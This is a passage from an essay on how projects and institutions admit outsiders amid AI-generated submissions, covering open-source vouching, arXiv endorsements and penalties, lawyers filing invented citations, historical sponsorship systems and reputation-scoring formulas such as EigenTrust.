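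Whether maintainers can stay below 35 depends on what they can learn from a request, which is itself a text. Ghostty asks people to write it in their own voice and without AI. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of open-source AI policies, found several projects that accept AI-written code but require contributors to write their own descriptions and replies to reviewers. Jellyfin, a media server, bans language model output from all direct communication. Such rules are hard to enforce on a few sentences, which are too short for most watermarks and provide little evidence for a detector. So maintainers who use an allowlist still have to judge text, though it is shorter and they do so only once per sender. A maintainer who has seen the applicant's bug reports and chat messages, as Mainsail suggests, has much better evidence than the request alone provides.

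### Sharing lists between projects

Vouch can also read other projects' files, so that anyone one project trusts or has denounced automatically has the same status in another. Hashimoto's documentation describes this as a web of trust. It would spare good contributors from applying to each project separately, and Ghostty publishes its denouncements partly so that other projects can block the same accounts.

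Sharing allowlists also spreads mistakes. Suppose each of ten projects has an independent 2% chance of wrongly vouching for a given bad applicant. An applicant who tries all ten has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of getting into at least one. If the projects honour each other's lists, getting into one project gets the applicant into all ten. Similarly, a maintainer who unfairly denounces someone may shut that person out of projects that never dealt with them. A project can reduce the risk by importing lists only from projects whose standards it knows, but this also makes the network of shared lists smaller.

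The essay *private open source* (2026) warns that vouching could help a patient attacker, because other members may be less careful once one has vouched for someone. The precedent is an account under the name Jia Tan, which spent about two years making useful contributions to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The account gained maintainer powers and used them to plant a backdoor, which an engineer discovered in 2024. An allowlist based on past behaviour would not have kept Jia Tan out. Such an attack takes years of work, though, so it is a much greater threat to a project's security than to its maintainers' reading time.

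### Adoption and results

Eleven days after Hashimoto created Vouch's GitHub page, it had 3,024 stars, which work like bookmarks. Use has been more modest. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) analyzes the AI policies of 209 projects and identifies several that restrict outside code while their own maintainers work with AI agents. Of the five it describes in detail, only Ghostty runs a vouching system. OpenAI's Codex takes outside code by invitation only, and the web browser Ladybird takes no public pull requests.

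They say AI has changed what maintainers need from outsiders. A maintainer who understands a problem can now direct an agent to fix it in less time than it takes to review a stranger's fix. Maintainers still need to hear about problems, so these projects continue to welcome bug reports and discussion. If they are right, some projects have closed to outside code because it is no longer useful to them, and they would stay closed even if every patch were sound.

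Robles and German see two risks, whose effects they expect to take years to show. Insiders tend to vouch for people like themselves, and projects have usually found their next maintainers among people who started as uninvited contributors.

There is little evidence on whether vouching works. In November 2026, Raskin and colleagues still listed vouching and GitHub's controls among the responses that researchers had yet to assess. They found requests flagged as slop in only 76 of 10,000 popular projects. This is a lower bound because it counts only projects that used the word "slop" or something close to it, but it suggests that many projects have had little reason to restrict who can contribute.

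### GitHub's own controls

GitHub added simpler gates to its platform on 13 February 2026. Repositories can now turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Turning pull requests off also hides existing ones, but if they are limited to collaborators, everyone can still read and comment.

Limiting proposals to collaborators creates an allowlist, but collaborators have write access. A project can therefore accept a stranger's proposals only by also letting the stranger change the code. Vouch avoids this by adding a group of people who may propose changes but not make them.

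In June GitHub added a softer control. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that a project can cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at a time, and can put trusted contributors on a bypass list without giving them write access. Unknown contributors can still submit a few pull requests instead of being refused. Later that month GitHub also let projects restrict who can open issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). That setting affects outsiders more, because it closes the channel they would otherwise use to report problems and earn trust.

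GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers who like the cap on pull requests. One from AutoGPT said it had made the team want to review pull requests again. GitHub selected these comments and published no figures on the cap's effects. It reported that developers now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. It acknowledged that a cap in one project does not stop someone who opens pull requests in hundreds of projects. GitHub plans to exempt people automatically if they have an older account or an earlier merged contribution. This would replace a list that maintainers keep by hand with a rule based on the sender's record.

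GitHub conceded in February that such restrictions can "disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith", and gave this as its reason for making them optional. Established contributors already have access, and a spammer refused by one project can try another, but an honest newcomer often wants to contribute to one particular project. A user replying to GitHub's *New release* announcement accused the company of gatekeeping and asked it to detect pull requests from AI agents instead. But many maintainers, including Hashimoto, accept AI-written code, so detecting it would not identify the pull requests they want to refuse.

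### arXiv's endorsements

The preprint server arXiv uses an allowlist at a much larger scale. It holds nearly three million manuscripts, and its moderators check whether submissions are appropriate but do not peer-review them. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter usually needed only an email address from a reputable university or research institute. Jones (2026) reports that since 21 January, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt.

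The old arXiv rule was an allowlist of institutions, and it failed because people at those institutions were sending in bad papers. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described a rising number of fraudulent submissions, a large fraction of them generated with AI. In remarks that Library Learning Space (2026) reproduced, he said the new rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. Many such people have a university email address, which confirms that they study or work there but is weak evidence that they can do research.

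An arXiv endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the field that are between three months and five years old, so someone who gets in with generated papers cannot use them to admit others for the first three months. The endorser should know the applicant or see the paper, and should check that the paper suits the field, but need not read it closely or confirm that it is correct. Endorsers can also report that they do not want to endorse someone. arXiv keeps these reports private, whereas Ghostty publishes its denouncements.

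The rule has exceptions. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, authors may be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional address and have already claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. A doctoral student who has published with a supervisor may therefore not need to request endorsement. Those who must ask are mostly people with neither an institution nor co-authors on arXiv, and students whose first paper has no co-authors.

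In March 2026 arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time, more than double the 2020 figure, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. Endorsement affects only part of that growth because it doesn't apply to authors who have already been admitted. In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, most of the authors whose output rose after they adopted language models would not need a new endorsement.

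Some of the work of vetting has moved from arXiv's moderators to its authors, who do it unpaid. Monperrus, a researcher who receives many endorsement requests, reports getting more of them because of generative AI. He now applies three tests, the first of which is a verified LinkedIn profile. A company that checks identity documents thus helps to decide who may post a physics or computing paper, although arXiv did not choose it for the task. One astronomer refuses every request because sorting them takes too long. If enough endorsers do the same, admission will depend more on knowing an endorser than on the quality of the paper.

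An independent researcher's *Open Letter* (2026) makes a related complaint about endorsement, arguing that the requirement puts some groups at a structural disadvantage. The researcher had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. The letter proposes a provisional route in which arXiv itself would review a newcomer's paper. This would restore access for people without contacts, but it would also return to moderators the reading that the rule was meant to spare them.

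### Punishing the sender for the text

On 14 May 2026 the arXiv moderator Thomas Dietterich announced that authors who submit AI output without checking it would lose access for a year, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day. After that, he said, arXiv would accept their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave a milder account to CERN Courier (2026). He said that some suspended authors will have to show peer-reviewed work, depending on the offence, and that this requirement typically ends after three such papers.

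The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", in Sigurðsson's words, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model asking the author to fill in the real numbers. arXiv runs a detection program to find suspicious papers, and readers can report others, but a high detector score alone does not meet the standard. This is a sensible way to use a detector that sometimes errs, because a person checks the papers it flags for a fault that anyone can confirm.

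The evidence comes from the text, and the punishment falls on the sender. A simple calculation shows when it should work. Suppose that checking a paper properly takes the author h hours, that arXiv catches an unchecked error with probability p, and that losing access for a year is as bad for the author as losing L hours of work. A self-interested author will check if

h < pL.

If checking a paper takes two hours and losing a year of arXiv access is as bad as losing 200 hours, the penalty makes checking worthwhile whenever arXiv catches more than 1% of errors. Someone with a throwaway account loses only the time it takes to open another. If that takes a minute, the penalty wouldn't make checking worthwhile even if arXiv caught every error.

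Endorsement and suspension therefore support each other. Without endorsement, suspension would amount to a blocklist, and a suspended author could return under another name. A new identity now needs a new endorser, so the threat of losing the old one is some deterrent. Similarly, denouncing an account in Ghostty would achieve little if a new account could open pull requests immediately.

Punishing someone for a fabricated paper requires knowing who is responsible, which can be unclear. Dietterich's announcement covered all listed authors. Sigurðsson explained that arXiv usually holds co-authors jointly responsible, but only if they agreed to appear on the paper. When an author adds other people's names without permission, arXiv generally refers that author to their institution. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main sanction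 to the collaboration and may suspend the individual.

The rule catches little besides carelessness. As The Next Web noted, it will miss papers that are fluent but false, and authors who fabricate data. Authors can also find and remove a leftover note or an invented reference with a quick search, so the evidence will become scarcer as people learn what arXiv looks for. Sigurðsson said such tools have a short useful life for this reason, and that testing and installing them is the hard part. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could keep up with the volume.

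### Licensed lawyers and invented cases

Courts have a much stricter allowlist than any software project. To represent a client, a lawyer generally needs to have a law degree, pass the bar examination and hold a licence that a disciplinary body can revoke. L in the formula above is almost as large as it can be, yet lawyers have still filed documents citing court decisions that a chatbot invented.

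The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, researched a brief with ChatGPT, which supplied several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court that heard the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca did not check the decisions. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

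The court's list worked as designed here, since an admitted lawyer signed the filing. But admitting a sender and approving a text are separate decisions, and they need very different levels of confidence. In the running example, a reader should open an item if more than 10% of that sender's items are good. Accepting an item unread is riskier. Suppose that acting on a bad item costs d = 50 hours, that reading takes c = 0.5 hours, and that a reader always spots a bad item. Skipping the check then pays only if the share of bad items is below

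c/d = 0.5/50 = 1%.

Known senders, 60% of whose items are good, easily pass the first test but badly fail the second. A lawyer's licence is a reason for the court to hear a filing, but the opposing lawyers and the judge still have to look up the cases it cites. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers exposed the invented decisions when they could not find them.

OpenAI invites people to contribute to Codex, but Robles and German could not tell from the project's public rules whether an invitation admits the person from then on or covers a single contribution. Ghostty more clearly separates approving a person from approving a contribution. A vouched contributor may open pull requests, but each one should address a problem that the maintainers have already accepted, and a maintainer still reviews it.

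The usual reply is that a known sender can be held to account. This has force, because a judge can fine a named lawyer and a bar association can suspend one, while nobody can do much to an anonymous account. But a penalty deters only people who see the risk. Schwartz testified that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases, and to someone who believes it can't, the risk looks like zero and no fine is large enough. That excuse is less believable now that fines have been widely reported, and the threat should work better on lawyers who have heard of them.

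Cases have continued despite licensing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and it held several hundred by the end of 2025. We can't tell from the total whether licensing helps, because it grows as more people use chatbots and as courts get better at spotting the results, and nobody knows how many filings contained no invented material. Many entries also concern people who represented themselves, which they can do without being on any list. A judge can fine them, as with lawyers, but can't threaten their licence because they don't have one.

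## Admission by invitation in the past

A maintainer who vouches for a newcomer does what clubs, learned societies and websites asked of their members long before language models. These institutions admitted an outsider because a member was willing to use up one of a few invitations, risk their own reputation, or both.

These older invitation systems ran for years, and one has run for centuries, so they show how sponsors behave over time. The vouching systems in open source are too new to show this. Nobody designed the older systems to keep out machine-written text. The Royal Society, for example, wanted better-qualified Fellows, and Google could not yet give everyone a mailbox.

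### What a sponsor can lose

Invitation systems differ most in what happens to a sponsor whose guest misbehaves. Some impose no liability. Under reputational liability, people can see who invited whom and think less of a careless sponsor. Under formal liability, the institution can penalise the sponsor, much as a lender can demand repayment from a loan's guarantor.

Suppose that inviting someone is worth b to the sponsor, in gratitude, company or money. The guest has a probability r of causing trouble that others trace back to the sponsor, who then loses L. A self-interested sponsor will invite the guest if

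r < b/L.

If an invitation is worth half an hour to the sponsor, who would lose ten hours if the guest caused trouble, the sponsor invites only people whose chance of causing trouble is below 5%. If the sponsor would lose nothing, they have no reason to refuse anyone who offers something in return. But a heavy penalty also keeps out good people. A sponsor who gains nothing from a good guest does best to invite nobody. In the running example, by contrast, a maintainer would gladly read work from a stranger whose work is good only one time in five.

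A quota, by contrast, makes a sponsor choose between candidates, even if nobody ever traces a bad guest back to them. The sponsor will favour the best candidate only if they care about quality, and may otherwise choose the highest bidder. When Gmail opened in April 2004, people needed an invitation to join, and Google gave existing users a few to hand out. Some users sold theirs on eBay. They had nothing to lose by inviting a stranger, and Google learned very little from the invitations about who was joining. That did not matter much to Google, which was trying to slow the service's growth, not select its users. It let everyone sign up in 2007.

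### Signed certificates at the Royal Society

When the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, began in 1660, a candidate needed a proposal from only one Fellow, as members are called, before the others voted. In 1682 the Society's Council complained that this was not bringing in qualified people. Fellows rarely voted against anyone because they presumed that the proposer knew the candidate well, though perhaps nobody had vetted them.

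After several attempts at a remedy, the Council drafted a rule in December 1730 that required at least three Fellows to sign a paper describing the candidate's qualifications and any inventions or writings. A copy hung in the meeting room for ten ordinary meetings before the vote. Everyone could see who was recommending whom and on what grounds, so the signers put their reputations at risk.

Bushell (2021), in *Certified success*, writes that the certificates began to broaden the Fellowship beyond wealthy gentlemen. The instrument-maker William Harrison, for example, had worked with his father on a clock accurate enough for navigation at sea. He entered in 1765 with the signatures of 23 Fellows, including Benjamin Franklin. But the rule exempted the people whom Fellows might most want to please. A peer, a peer's son, a privy councillor, a foreign prince or an ambassador needed only one proposer,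 and the Fellows could vote on the same day.

A century later, in *An examination into some charges brought against one of the twenty-four candidates* (1830), the mathematician Charles Babbage quoted a letter from a candidate to his proposer, a former Secretary of the Society. The candidate recalled that he had resisted out of modesty until the Secretary insisted. Babbage also described how election usually went. Any three Fellows signed a paper, the paper hung for ten weeks, and a candidate nobody had heard of was sure to get in. If the candidate had written something on science, members asked what he had done to deserve the honour, and he might well fail. In fourteen years Babbage had seen few rejections, all of them of known people.

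The certificate was meant to bring a candidate's achievements to the voters' attention, yet by this account it helped candidates who had none. Babbage was campaigning for reform and had reason to exaggerate, but the mechanism is plausible. Voters who knew nothing about a candidate had no grounds to object, and the three signers risked little when nobody expected their signatures to mean much. The Society also had a financial reason not to be strict, since each new Fellow paid £50. Babbage listed what several societies charged for the right to put letters after one's name and worked out the average price per letter.

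Fellows sometimes voted against candidates. In November 1835, The Spectator printed a correspondent's note about a ballot in which they had just rejected one candidate and nearly rejected another. The correspondent thought it curious that such a Tory society had elected a Radical with no votes against him, and added that the Fellows had always been careful to exclude charlatans.

In 1847 the Society began holding a single election each year, limited it to fifteen new Fellows, and made certificates compulsory. The cap made admission more selective than requiring three signatures had, because a weak candidate now took a place from a better one, whose supporters had a reason to object.

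The cap did not help people whom the Fellows did not know or would not consider. Several Fellows tried to propose the physicist Hertha Ayrton in 1902 and failed, so her exclusion cannot be blamed on a lack of contacts. The Society elected its first two women, Kathleen Lonsdale and Marjory Stephenson, in 1945, 285 years after its foundation.

Contacts did matter later. By 2001 a certificate needed six signatures, and the Society cut the number to two. AIM25's *Certificates of Election and Candidature*, an archive catalogue, explains that the larger number might have discriminated against women, people in new subjects, and people at institutions with few Fellows. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that a candidate in an established field knows, on average, eight Fellows well enough to ask for a signature, and an equally good candidate in a new field knows two. Suppose also that the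 actual numbers vary by chance around these averages, following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts.

| Signatures required | Established field: share who can get them | New field: share who can get them |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 81% | 2% |
| Two | 99.7% | 59% |

Requiring six signatures makes the established candidate about fifty times as likely to reach the ballot, while requiring two makes them less than twice as likely. Extra signatures partly measure how many insiders the candidate has met, so they add less rigour than they seem to.

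The Society could lower its requirement because a signature no longer had much influence on who was admitted. In 2005, committees of specialists reviewed 564 candidates for a few dozen places. The Society also keeps the proposers' names from the public for 50 years. A signature now gets a candidate a careful reading, but selection depends mostly on the committees and the limit on places.

### Papers sponsored by academy members

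A scientific journal offers a better test of sponsors because its papers have a measurable, if imperfect, outcome. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), the journal of the US academy, was founded in 1914. For eighty years, outsiders could publish there only through a member. The author sent the paper to the member, who chose reviewers and passed the paper and reviews to the editorial board. PNAS called these papers "communicated" and printed the member's name on them. Members could also "contribute" their own papers, and they chose the reviewers for those too.

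In 1995 the journal added a route for outsiders to submit papers directly, as at most other journals. By 2007 direct submissions made up 84% of the papers that PNAS received but only 50% of those it published. The remaining 16% of submissions, which came through members, filled the other half. The chance of publication was therefore

(50/16) / (50/84) ≈ 5

times as high for a paper that came through a member. This does not prove favouritism. Members may have turned away weak papers before they reached the journal, and authors had already revised many of them in response to reviewers.

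If members had merely done favours for friends, the papers they let through should have been worse. Rand and Pfeiffer (2009), in *Systematic Differences in Impact across Publication Tracks at PNAS*, compared citations to 2,695 papers that the journal published between June 2004 and April 2005. By May 2009, the median was 32.5 citations for direct submissions, 31 for communicated papers and 28 for contributed papers. The difference between direct and communicated papers could easily be due to chance. After Rand and Pfeiffer adjusted for subject, date and open access, contributed papers had about 10% fewer citations than direct submissions.

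Members thus sponsored strangers' papers without any visible loss of quality, but there was some loss when they sponsored their own. Incentives could explain the difference. At the time, a member could communicate only two papers a year, and each put the member's name on someone else's work. With a contributed paper, the member was both sponsor and author, so the journal had no independent judgement to rely on. Rand and Pfeiffer suggest that the editorial board may also have rejected weak communicated papers. They could not rule this out because they saw only published papers.

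Rand and Pfeiffer also found that citations varied more among contributed papers than among direct submissions. By 2009, the least-cited tenth of contributed papers had about 30% fewer citations than the least-cited tenth of direct ones, and the most-cited tenth had about 10% more. They suggest that an easier route for researchers with strong records may let through unusual work that ordinary review would slow down or soften. That would be an argument for trusting the source, but a prominent member's paper may also attract more citations than an equally good one by an unknown author. The advantage also looks weaker in later papers. Among those from 2007 to 2020, contributed papers were over-represented among the least cited in every field, and slightly over-represented among the most cited only in the social sciences.

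The privilege saved members time as well as effort. In the biological sciences, contributed papers took an average of 75 days from submission to acceptance in those years, compared with 121 for direct submissions. In 2020, PNAS gave its acceptance rate for direct submissions as 14%. EASE's *Publication in PNAS* (2014), a summary of an investigation in *Nature*, reports that most members averaged fewer than one contributed paper a year and that only a few used their full allowance, which by then was four. Men used the route more than women.

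Members who picked their own reviewers could pick friendly ones, and PNAS (2011) explained that this had made members of its editorial board worry about conflicts of interest. From January 2009, members with a significant conflict had to use the direct route. The journal abolished communicated papers in 2010, mainly, it said, because few authors still used that route. Many academy members and outsiders thought it also wanted to answer charges of cronyism. Later changes further reduced members' control over review. Reviewers' names had to appear on contributed papers from October 2015, the editorial office began to run the reviews in 2017, and each member's yearly limit fell from four contributed papers to two in 2020.

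The Scholarly Kitchen's *PNAS Tighter Editorial Policy Improves NAS Papers* (2016) reported that, as the rules tightened, the citation gap between contributed papers and other submissions shrank from 13.6% for 2005 papers to 2.2% for 2014 papers. The timing is consistent with the idea that sponsors take more care when others can see and limit what they do, although the mix of papers on each route also changed over those years.

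The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) thus closed the route that let members help outsiders publish, although those papers were as good as the rest. Outsiders no longer needed it once they could submit directly. The journal kept the route for members' own papers, which were somewhat worse. Members still benefit from that route, and the journal's page still lists contributed submissions among the things members can do.

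The microbiology journal *mBio* copied this second route in 2009 with tighter limits. Members of the American Academy of Microbiology could submit one paper a year with reviews they had obtained themselves, and each reviewer had to attest that the paper was among the top 10% in its field. In an editorial for the journal, *The mBio American Academy of Microbiology Submission Track in 2017*, Casadevall and Shenk (2017) wrote that they had no evidence of abuse after eight years and that these papers were cited as often as the journal's regular ones. Although this evidence comes from the journal itself, it suggests that self-sponsorship does less harm when each member can use it only once a year.

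### Signatures on encryption keys

In the examples so far, a central body kept the list of members. The users of PGP, an email encryption program released in 1991, tried to do without a central body. Each user has a public key, which others use to send them encrypted messages or check their signatures. Anyone can create a key and label it with any name, so users need a way to tell whether a key labelled "Bob" belongs to Bob.

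PGP users solved this by signing one another's keys. According to Netzschleuder's *pgp_strong* dataset page, a signature certifies that a key belongs to the person named in it. The FAQ for Wotsap, a program that looks for chains of signatures between two keys, says a user can verify someone's key either by meeting that person or by relying on someone the user has met. To make many such connections at once, users held key-signing parties, where they checked one another's identity documents and the short codes that identify each key, and signed the keys afterwards. The resulting network of signatures is called the web of trust.

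Signing keys takes an evening and a little attention, and signers have no quota and face no penalty. If Alice signs an impostor's key, other users can stop relying on her signatures, but they first have to find out, and each has to decide separately. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) therefore examined how long the chains between users were and whether there was more than one, since a single chain fails if any signer along it was careless. Most users' collections of keys had too few independent signatures to give much assurance.

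A signature confirms who Bob is, but not whether he is honest, competent or worth reading. The Debian project, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, made this distinction when it used the web of trust for admission. Existing developers have to sign an applicant's key, and a developer has to separately vouch for the applicant as a future colleague.

The public servers that stored PGP keys accepted signatures on them from anyone and could not delete those signatures. In June 2019 attackers attached many thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known developers, and software that downloaded those keys could stop working. The makers of GnuPG, the most widely used version of the program, responded by having it ignore other people's signatures from these servers by default. That removed the easiest way to find out who had vouched for whom. Because signatures took no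 effort to generate, the attackers could flood the system without fooling anyone, much as the duplicate pull requests flooded Francia.

### The public tree at Lobsters

Lobsters, a site where programmers share and discuss links, has made inviters publicly accountable since 2012. A newcomer needs an invitation from a member, and the site publishes a tree of who invited whom. The guide *Lobste.rs* describes this as a light form of accountability that does not make every inviter responsible for every bad guest. But moderators can also act against inviters. When one user exploited a flaw in the site to collect members' personal data and threatened to publish it, a moderator issued several bans. One reason given was that the person who had invited this user had used their account only to promote a security product.

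The tree helps against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many people. Suppose a spammer gets one account, invites ten more, and has each of those invite another ten. These 111 accounts would look unrelated on an open site, but on Lobsters they form a single branch. A moderator who finds one of them can follow the tree to the rest and to the member who invited the first.

Someone still has to keep track of who invited whom and how the guests behave. *What's the over-under on this being vibecoded?* (2026), a set of notes from February by the administrator of Lobsters, includes a plan to name the inviter in messages to moderators about new users. Inviters cannot get better at choosing if they never learn how their guests behaved, whatever the penalty for choosing badly. In *Comments of people you've invited* (2026), a Lobsters member asked in March for a page with the newest comments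 by one's guests, because inviters could not easily tell whether they were choosing well.

Tildes, another discussion site that uses invitations, has had similar debates. One member wrote in *A building block for the trust system* that the risk of being banned or losing the right to invite had made them more cautious. This is one person's account, but it fits the rule r < b/L. Another proposal, *Brainstorming trust system ideas*, would lower a sponsor's standing for a guest's bad behaviour and, if the sponsor were banned, demote all their guests to uninvited status. People without contacts could still join uninvited, but they could make only one post and five comments a day until a member vouched for them. The same limits would penalise well-behaved guests for a sponsor's misconduct.

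People without contacts on Lobsters can get to know members in its chat room and ask for an invitation there. Authors whose work someone has posted to the site can ask there too. This suits people who have the time and confidence to chat with strangers. The site has stayed small, with about 2,500 monthly users after more than thirteen years of steady, controlled growth, according to the blogger artlu. Its founder, Joshua Stein (2023), wrote that it had not grown into what he hoped, but that he was proud of the invite tree. Things other than the invitation rule may have held it back, such as competition from the much larger Hacker News.

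Members admitted by invitation have still had their writing judged. In *Banned on Lobsters*, a blogger says that a moderator barred him from posting links to his own blog after deciding that a language model had written one of his articles. He says that he wrote it himself and that the moderator mistook a joke on his website for an admission. If his account is right, the moderator relied on a guess about the text even though the member had a known history.

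### Careful sponsors, familiar guests

The cases differ in what a careless sponsor stood to lose and in what became of the gate.

| Gate | What a careless sponsor lost | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Society certificates | Some standing among Fellows | Still in use, with a yearly cap since 1847 and fewer signatures since 2001 |
| Communicated papers at PNAS | Some standing, and one of two places a year | Closed in 2010, after a direct route had opened |
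| PGP signatures | Almost nothing | GnuPG ignores those from public servers by default |
| Gmail invitations | Nothing | Opened to everyone in 2007 |
| Lobsters invitations | Possibly their own account | Still required |

Sponsors seem to have been most careful where invitations were scarce and their names stayed attached to them. The communicated papers are the best evidence, because they compared well with ordinary submissions and are the only case with a measured outcome for strangers whom sponsors let in. The Royal Society recorded its sponsors' names, but invitations were not scarce until 1847, and sponsors signed readily. Gmail's invitations were scarce, but users sold them, since their names did not stay attached. These five cases had different purposes, so they cannot settle whether scarcity or a lasting name matters more.

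Sponsors can only invite people they come across, so each of these systems favoured people already close to its members. The Royal Society cut its signature requirement for that reason. Lobsters points newcomers to its chat room, and PGP users had to be able to get to a signing party. Careful sponsors make this worse, because the people they can judge to be low-risk are mostly people they know.

Google loosened its invitation rules because it wanted more users. PNAS began sending outsiders' papers to reviewers whom the authors' friends had not chosen. The Royal Society kept its signatures but capped admissions and left the real selection to committees. None of these institutions changed its rules because sponsors had become better at choosing. Where outsiders gained a fairer chance without a loss of quality, it was because someone took on the job of reading their work.

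Sponsors' ability to consider requests from strangers is the part of this system that carries over least well to a flood of synthetic text. A member who communicated a paper to PNAS usually had a finished piece of research to read, and until recently an outsider needed months to produce one. That effort kept most people away, so sponsors had few requests to consider. A sponsor who now gets a hundred fluent requests from strangers has the same problem as the maintainer who hoped to rely on sponsors. The sponsor can either read the requests, which takes the time that vouching was meant to save, or vouch only for people they already know.

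## Reputation

A sponsor's recommendation is useful mainly because the sponsor knows how the candidate has worked before. Reputation gives the reader that record without a sponsor.

Reputation comes from a person's record, while fame is how many people know their name. A contributor with forty accepted software patches may be unknown outside one project, and a celebrated chemist may never have submitted a patch. Readers often confuse reputation with fame, which favors famous people. A new account has an identity but no reputation, and someone vouching for its holder can stand in for the missing record.

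### Turning a record into a number

The simplest way to score a sender is to count their good and bad items and calculate

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

A newcomer scores 1/2, and a sender with eight good items and no bad ones scores 9/10. If one of the eight had been bad, the score would be 8/10. The formula adds one imaginary good item and one imaginary bad one to every sender's record. Without them, a sender with a single good item would score 100%, which is far too high for so little evidence.

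In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed the formula for online marketplaces such as eBay. It follows from assuming that, before any evidence, a sender's true share of good items is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They also suggested giving less weight to older feedback, since people change. Suppose a sender delivers twenty good items and then three bad ones. The plain formula gives 21/25, or 0.84. If each new item reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth, the score drops to 0.51. With that reduction, however, even a sender with no bad items can never score above 0.86.

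### Where a newcomer should start

A starting score of 0.5 amounts to a guess that half of strangers' items are good. In the running example only 5% are, and reading an item is worthwhile only if its chance of being good is above 10%. A maintainer who trusted the 0.5 would open all hundred items from strangers and lose 25 hours. Changing the imaginary items to 0.1 good and 1.9 bad fixes this by starting newcomers at 0.05, while keeping the total at two.

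| Record | Score if newcomers start at 0.5 | Score if newcomers start at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| One bad | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| One good | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Seven good, one bad | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Eight good | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A low starting score also discourages people from abandoning a name with a bad record. A sender with one good item and four bad ones scores 0.29 under the first rule and could raise that to 0.5 by opening a new account. Under the second rule the same sender scores 0.16, and a new account would lower that to 0.05. The low start puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, but economists have proved that where new names are free, a community can do no better than to impose some disadvantage of this kind.

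But a maintainer who never opens items with less than a 10% chance of being good will never open a newcomer's item, so no newcomer can build a record. Reading strangers' items can still be worthwhile in the long run, even though it loses time at first. Finding one good stranger takes a net five hours. By the formula, that person's next item has a 37% chance of being good, which makes it worth about 1.3 hours after subtracting reading time. Four more items make up for the time spent searching, but the maintainer loses time overall if good strangers send one patch and leave.

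### Trust that spreads through a network

Few readers have dealt with every sender themselves, so they may want to use other people's experience. But it is hard to decide whose experience to trust, since a spammer can open fifty accounts that all praise one another.

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) deals with file-sharing networks, where users downloaded music and other files directly from strangers' computers, and some strangers served decoys. It argues for identifying bad sources instead of bad files, because a bad source can produce a virtually unlimited number of files. The same reasoning supports vetting the sources of text.

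In EigenTrust, each member first rates the others by subtracting bad downloads from good ones and counting any negative result as zero. Dividing by the total turns the ratings into shares, so that each member has one unit of trust to give out, however many people they praise. Call the share that member j gives to member i c(j,i). The score t of member i is then

t(i) = (1 − a) × [c(1,i)·t(1) + … + c(n,i)·t(n)] + a·p(i).

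The part in brackets adds up everyone's trust in i, weighted by each person's own score. The last term gives a fixed portion a of all trust to a few members whom the system's designers trust in advance, such as its founders, and p(i) is member i's share of that portion. In matrix form, the equation is t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap. If a person wandered through the network, usually moving to someone the current member trusts but jumping to one of these pre-trusted members with probability a, each member's score would be the share of time the person spent with them.

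Suppose a is 0.2 and the network has four accounts. Ana is the founder, Ben is an honest member, and X and Y are fakes. Ana and Ben trust each other, and X and Y vouch only for each other. The fakes' scores must then satisfy X = 0.8Y and Y = 0.8X, so both scores are zero. Now suppose X fools Ben, who gives X half of his trust.

| Account | Fakes vouch only for each other | Ben gives X half of his trust |
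|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Ben | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| X | 0 | 0.26 |
| Y | 0 | 0.21 |

One misplaced vouch gives the fakes 47% of all the trust, because they pass the trust they receive back and forth and lose only a fifth of it at each step. An honest newcomer who trusted Ana in return would have got 15% from the same vouch. The fakes would still get 47% in total if X had a thousand fake friends instead of one. An attacker gains nothing just by creating accounts, so the defence depends on how easily honest members can be fooled.

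A reputation system also depends on its founding members. Kamvar and colleagues found that without members trusted in advance, a ring of accounts that praise one another greatly raises its own scores. Someone therefore has to write a short list of trusted people at the start, and one dishonest person on it would undermine the rest.

In simulations where 40% of members were malicious, 87% of downloads were fake without the system and about 10% were fake with it. Half of that 10% would have occurred anyway, because the simulated honest users made mistakes in 5% of cases. Attackers did better when they mixed in good files. The most damaging mixture, half good and half fake, made 28% of all downloads fake.

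New members start with a reputation of zero, and the simulated network sends them 10% of requests so that they can build a record. An attacker can fill the pool of new members with thousands of accounts, each of which serves one bad file and disappears. The pool then becomes useless, and honest newcomers in it go unnoticed. Kamvar and colleagues suggested requiring some effort for each new account, such as reading distorted letters from an image, which computers could not do in 2003.

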